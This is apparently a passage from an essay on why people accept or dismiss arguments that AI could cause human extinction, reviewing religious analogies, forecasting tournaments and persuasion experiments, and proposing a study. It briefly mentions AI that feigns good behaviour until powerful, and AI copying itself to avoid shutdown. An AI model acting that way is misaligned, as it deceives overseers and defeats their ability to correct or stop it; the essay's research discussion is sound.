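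Other critics suspect less noble motives. In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, Russell Johnson of the University of Chicago Divinity School compares AI doomsayers with Christians who take comfort in signs that the end is near, because the signs confirm God's power and these Christians see themselves as on God's side. He draws on Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who argue in a book about AI hype that some of those who warn of extinction want to make their products seem powerful and attract investment. Bender and Hanna accept that others who signed the public warnings are genuinely concerned. A financial motive is a good reason to discount what a chief executive says about the danger, whether the executive warns of it or denies it.

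The charge that predictions of doom repeat religious prophecy goes further, because it concerns the story as well as the people who tell it. Thelot describes a pattern common to many prophecies of the end, in which the present world is corrupt, a prophet gives warning, and a time of suffering follows. When humanity's survival is at stake, a saviour intervenes and a perfect world begins. In the AI version, superintelligence resembles the Antichrist, and the technologist who makes it safe takes the saviour's place. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

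The pattern fits some people better than others. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion on whom Thelot draws, wrote about writers who look forward to a paradise in which people move their minds into machines. They believe evolution guarantees this new world, as earlier believers thought God did. Someone who thinks AI will simply kill everyone expects no saviour and no paradise. Thelot's comparison describes a whole culture of talk about AI, among both optimists and pessimists, and few people believe every part of it.

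Even a close resemblance doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Thelot gives the example of scientists who divert an approaching asteroid at the last moment, which also follows the pattern. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth, their warning would fit the pattern too, but the danger would still be real. Rejecting the warning because it sounds like the Book of Revelation would be another case of the genetic fallacy.

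The resemblance still matters somewhat. If people tell stories about the end of the world in every age, whether or not it is in danger, then the popularity of such a story today is poor evidence that it is true, just as an engineer who always says "safe" gives poor evidence of safety. A listener should therefore set aside how many people feel that the end is near and look at their reasons. Warnings about the climate can sound just as apocalyptic, but climate scientists can show that models from decades ago predicted much of the warming that followed. People who predict extinction from AI have no such record, and they could never complete one, because nobody would be left to confirm that the extinction had happened.

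Some religious commentators make the comparison without dismissing the danger. An evangelical writer for The Gospel Coalition (2025) grew up in the 1970s among charts that matched Soviet troop movements to the Bible, when Hal Lindsey's bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* suggested the end would come within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948. The writer also remembers rumours, which came from a novel, of a "Beast computer" in Brussels that would serve the Antichrist. Graphs of AI's progress give the writer the same sense of a countdown. But the warnings about AI come from people who build the technology and describe specific engineering problems, so the writer thinks Christians can't dismiss them as mere anxiety.

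Those who expect doom should also be able to say what would change their minds. Many of them warn that a dangerous machine might behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. This is a reasonable concern, but it can make a belief immune to evidence if bad behaviour in tests confirms the danger and good behaviour confirms the deception. Probability theory rules this out. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of what she would believe after good and bad results, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is:

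P(doom) = P(good) × P(doom if good) + P(bad) × P(doom if bad).

Suppose she puts the chance of doom at 20%, thinks good test results are 70% likely, and would raise her estimate to 40% after bad ones. Then good results must lower it to about 11%, because 0.7 × 11.4% + 0.3 × 40% = 20%. She could consistently hold that a dangerous machine would pass every test, so a pass should not change her estimate. But then her fear must be based on something other than tests, and she should be able to say what it is and what discovery would weaken it. One such discovery might be a reliable way to read a machine's goals from its inner workings.

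## How much time and argument it takes to change a mind

Some people who worry about AI say that others dismiss the argument for extinction quickly because it takes many hours to absorb. If they are right, a person who dismisses it after five minutes may be new to the subject and have no hidden trust in God or a just world. But if people still dismiss the argument after spending weeks on it, unfamiliarity can't be the whole reason.

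The blogger Scott Alexander made a version of this claim in July 2023, after AI experts and skilled forecasters had discussed extinction for months in a forecasting tournament and still disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes his view that many participants had never really encountered the arguments before. He thought that two months or so of debate, alongside many other topics, "probably isn't enough for even a smart person" to take them in. In that passage he doesn't give a number of hours or evidence for any particular length of time.

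### Understanding, checking and accepting

Most adults could follow the four-step argument in a quarter of an hour, but checking it takes much longer. Someone who wants to know whether training gives machines the goals their makers intended has to learn how training works, read the experiments and compare the arguments of experts who disagree. Even then she may not be able to settle the question, because some of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

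Accepting the consequences of the argument is a separate step. A father might find nothing wrong with the argument and still need months to decide whether it should affect his work or his savings. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) identifies obstacles to both understanding and acceptance. People underestimate exponential growth, avoid thinking about death, and find little in stories of extinction that connects with their own lives. In its message test, with 1,063 respondents, extinction was the least effective theme for mobilising people in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential. That doesn't show that the respondents rejected the idea that AI could cause extinction. The theme may have been less effective because people can't do anything about superintelligence right away, as a parent can about a child's chatbot.

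Many AI safety researchers have spent thousands of hours on the subject and are worried, but this doesn't show that the hours made them worried. Suppose 100 people read about the danger for ten hours each and 20 are convinced. If 15 of those 20 and only 2 of the other 80 continue to a thousand hours, and nobody changes their mind after the tenth hour, then 15 of the 17 people with a thousand hours (88%) believe in the danger. Similarly, philosophers who specialise in religion believe in God far more often than other philosophers do, and an atheist can reasonably suspect that many of them chose the subject because they already believed.

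### The persuasion tournament

The tournament that Alexander discussed ran from June to October 2022. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together experts and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and gave them incentives to share persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

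Months of discussion also didn't make either group good at predicting AI. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems had reached that standard by 2025, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. These errors are a reason not to assume that long debate guarantees good judgement, though they don't show that the superforecasters are wrong about extinction.

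### Eight weeks of argument

Critics of the tournament said that participants had not engaged with each other enough and that too few could make a good case for the danger. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

The institute chose 11 "sceptics" from tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew the field, and the institute expected their estimates to be above 10%. It began looking for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

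The participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each of them had a video call with a member of the other group, usually with a moderator, and tried to summarise that person's views. The sceptics read a series of essays on the importance of AI, and most of them attended three one-hour sessions with experts on the danger from AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

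Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

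The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved in either direction as a group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. However, three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously, which they could have learned from the news. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had just come out.

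By the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other group did. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed, though they allow that a deeper understanding might take longer. No debate could count against the hours claim if its supporters could raise the required number whenever somebody remained unconvinced, for example by saying that 80 hours was too few.

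### What the two groups still disagreed about

The groups agreed about the first step of the argument for extinction. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically important areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Some sceptics thought a few tasks would always need humans, but the groups clearly weren't divided over whether machines can match human abilities.

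The two groups disagreed much more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force that determines the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond.

The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very miserable within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The sceptics therefore don't seem to assume that everything will turn out well. But some of these outcomes leave survivors, so a sceptic who believed that extinction in particular would not be allowed to happen could have given the same answer.

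The sceptics' other estimates show how hard it is to tell whether religious belief affects a forecast. They gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, about eight times their estimate for existential catastrophe. Someone who believes that God always preserves a few people would also think a disaster with survivors much more likely than one without. The sceptics' reason for the difference was practical, that an AI would struggle to kill people in remote places.

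Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the dispute to differences in "worldview". The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group thought about how many large mammals died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Religious believers and atheists alike could hold either worldview.

The project also asked participants what would change their minds, which few surveys of doubters do. They looked for questions that events would answer by 2030. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The report illustrates how informative the better questions were with an invented sceptic who puts the risk at 1%, and who would raise that to about 3.4% if the answer was yes and lower it to about 0.4% if it was no. The answer to the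 best question for bringing the groups together would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Still, the sceptics said in advance which evidence would worry them, so by 2030 researchers can check whether they responded as they said they would.

### An article, a video or an evening lecture

Short messages seem to change people's estimates more easily. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes a test by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers. The group gave 500 American and Dutch adults one news article or video each. One article was 500 words long, and one video lasted about six minutes. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

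The test had no control group. Participants answered the same question before and after a warning, and some may have raised their estimate because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to. The Observatory also found that, on average, 40% of people ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction afterwards. It grouped those who ranked AI lower with those who hadn't changed their ranking, so careless answers could have made the articles look effective.

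In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. According to its *AI x risk in the news*, average estimates rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item, and the largest rise followed an article by Yudkowsky in Time magazine. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Longer articles seemed to work better, but with so few articles this could easily be chance. A CNN item raised the mean estimate by about 9 points but was among those that changed the median least, so a minority of its audience probably raised their estimates a lot. Perhaps the others had beliefs that protected them from the message, or just found it unconvincing.

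*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three larger experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity, while a control group read nothing. In the two experiments that measured it, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale, as if one person in four had moved up by a single point. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses.

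These experiments are better evidence that a message caused the change, but the change was small. The question about capability was also vague. It asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so a reader could agree that AI is capable of killing everyone while being sure that it never will.

The longest of these short exposures was an event at Harvard in March 2026 that lasted about an hour. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

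The people who knew least about the subject changed most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. People's initial estimates did not reliably predict who would change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* warns that people who have just heard such a talk may feel pressure to report a higher number. Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves, and it had no control group.

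AI experts responded less to a short text. Field randomly gave each expert in his survey one of four passages that took less than five minutes to read. Three were about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a news story that didn't mention extinction. The experts' agreement with his nine statements barely changed. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the survey could have missed a modest effect.

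None of these studies reports whether the changes lasted. Otto mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but the Observatory didn't contact its own participants again.

### Why an article seems to do more than 80 hours

A change in percentage points can be misleading when people start from very different estimates, so the table shows how the odds changed in each group. The odds of an event are the probability that it will happen divided by the probability that it won't. The figures are rough because they come from group averages.

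| Study and group | Time spent | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto, members of the public | One article or video | 13.5% (mean) | 20.3% | 1.6 |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk*, Harvard audience | About an hour | 50.5% (mean) | 56.9% | 1.3 |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, sceptics | 80 hours | 0.10% (median) | 0.12% | 1.2 |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, concerned | 31 hours | 25% (median) | 20% | 0.75 |

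If an article multiplied a sceptic's odds by 1.6, her estimate would rise from 0.1% to 0.16%. She would have been as responsive as the readers in Otto's study, but the change in percentage points would be tiny. Raising her estimate from 0.1% to 25% would mean multiplying her odds by about 330, which would take about twelve articles as persuasive as those in the Observatory's first test. Each would also need entirely new evidence, but in practice the second would mostly repeat the first.

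The institute also chose its sceptics because they still doubted the danger after the tournament, which excluded anyone the arguments had already persuaded. Many of the Observatory's participants, by contrast, had probably never thought about the question, and the Harvard results suggest that arguments have more effect the first time people hear them.

Most of the short messages also presented only one side. In the long debate, each side heard the other's best arguments, and the two sets of arguments could cancel each other out. A forecaster who has to explain her estimate to opponents for two months is also less free to change it just to please a researcher.

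News may have more effect than any of these interventions. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked samples of Americans to name three likely causes of human extinction, without mentioning AI. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey. The Observatory suggests that faster progress and a summer of news about AI systems going rogue may explain the latest rise. The samples were small and some people didn't answer seriously, but an effect from news would fit what the sceptical forecasters said, that demonstrations would move them more than theory.

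### What the studies measured about their participants

These experiments reveal little about the worldview explanation because the researchers mostly recorded other things about people. The Observatory's first test compared participants by age, gender, education, country and field of work. At Harvard, people reported only their occupation and how much they had heard about the subject. Hoes and Gilardi list 19 outcomes, including belief in conspiracies and feelings about AI, but none concerns God, a just world or human specialness.

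Field's survey of experts came closest to measuring belief in human specialness. In it, 57% agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about. Experts' answers to this question had little connection with their other views on AI. That is weak evidence against the idea that experts dismiss the danger because they believe machines have no inner life, although the few safety researchers agreed more strongly than the rest.

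Rosenberg and colleagues do not include religion in their summary of the sources of disagreement in the long debate. With 22 participants, even a fairly strong link with religion would be hard to find, since a correlation would have to exceed about 0.42 to be statistically significant. The Observatory's samples were larger but may have included too few devout people. Peter Wildeford, commenting on the first test, noted that people on Prolific, which supplied the participants, are unusually liberal and educated. He said that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

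### A study that would test the explanation

A direct test would measure people's worldviews first, ideally some weeks before anyone mentioned AI, so that questions about God didn't influence answers about AI. Researchers would need to ask how likely people think it is that God or some other power would prevent human extinction (the credence in rescue, g), not just whether they believe in God. They could measure belief in a just world with the Just World Scale, and ask separately about human abilities, the soul and humanity's destiny.

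They would then randomly assign people to short deliberation, long deliberation or none. The first group might spend 15 minutes reading the best arguments on both sides. The second might spend 20 hours over eight weeks reading, questioning experts and arguing in small moderated groups. The third would only answer the questions, to show how much the news alone changed people's estimates.

Everyone would estimate both the overall chance of extinction from AI and q, the chance if nothing outside humanity intervenes. If 20 hours of argument raised everyone's q from 10% to 20%, someone who is 90% sure of a rescue would raise her overall estimate only from 1% to 2%. A researcher who looked only at percentage points would conclude that she had resisted the argument, though she had accepted as much of it as an atheist had. If faith also made her resist the argument about machines, her q would rise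 less than the atheist's, perhaps only to 12%.

Belief in a just world might instead lead people to accept each step of the argument but reject the conclusion. Researchers could test this by asking people for the probability of each step and comparing the product of these probabilities with each person's overall estimate. The overall estimates of strong believers in a just world should fall further below the product than other people's. If they instead give lower probabilities for particular steps, researchers could ask what evidence persuaded them.

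The follow-up should last at least six months, since a change that disappears in a week is of little interest. It should also include a choice with a cost, such as whether participants give part of their payment to AI safety research or keep it. Someone who keeps the money might be showing the third form of resistance, in which people raise their estimates but do nothing, or might doubt that the research would help.

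Such a study would be expensive but feasible. Suppose the effect of long rather than short deliberation differs between strong and weak believers by 0.3 standard deviations. If half the participants were strong believers and half were weak believers, the researchers would need about 1,400 people across the long and short deliberation groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That number would fall to about 700 if people's first estimates accounted for half the variation in their later ones, but the study would need more than this because people who argue together influence one another. If 350 of them deliberated for 20 hours each at $20 an hour, their pay would be $140,000.

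Keeping people in the study might be harder than paying for it. At Harvard, 40 people completed the first survey but not the second. If those who find extinction hardest to think about leave a 20-hour course early, the people who finish will seem more open to the idea than the group that started. Researchers should therefore try to get final answers from everyone they assigned, even those who quit after the first evening.
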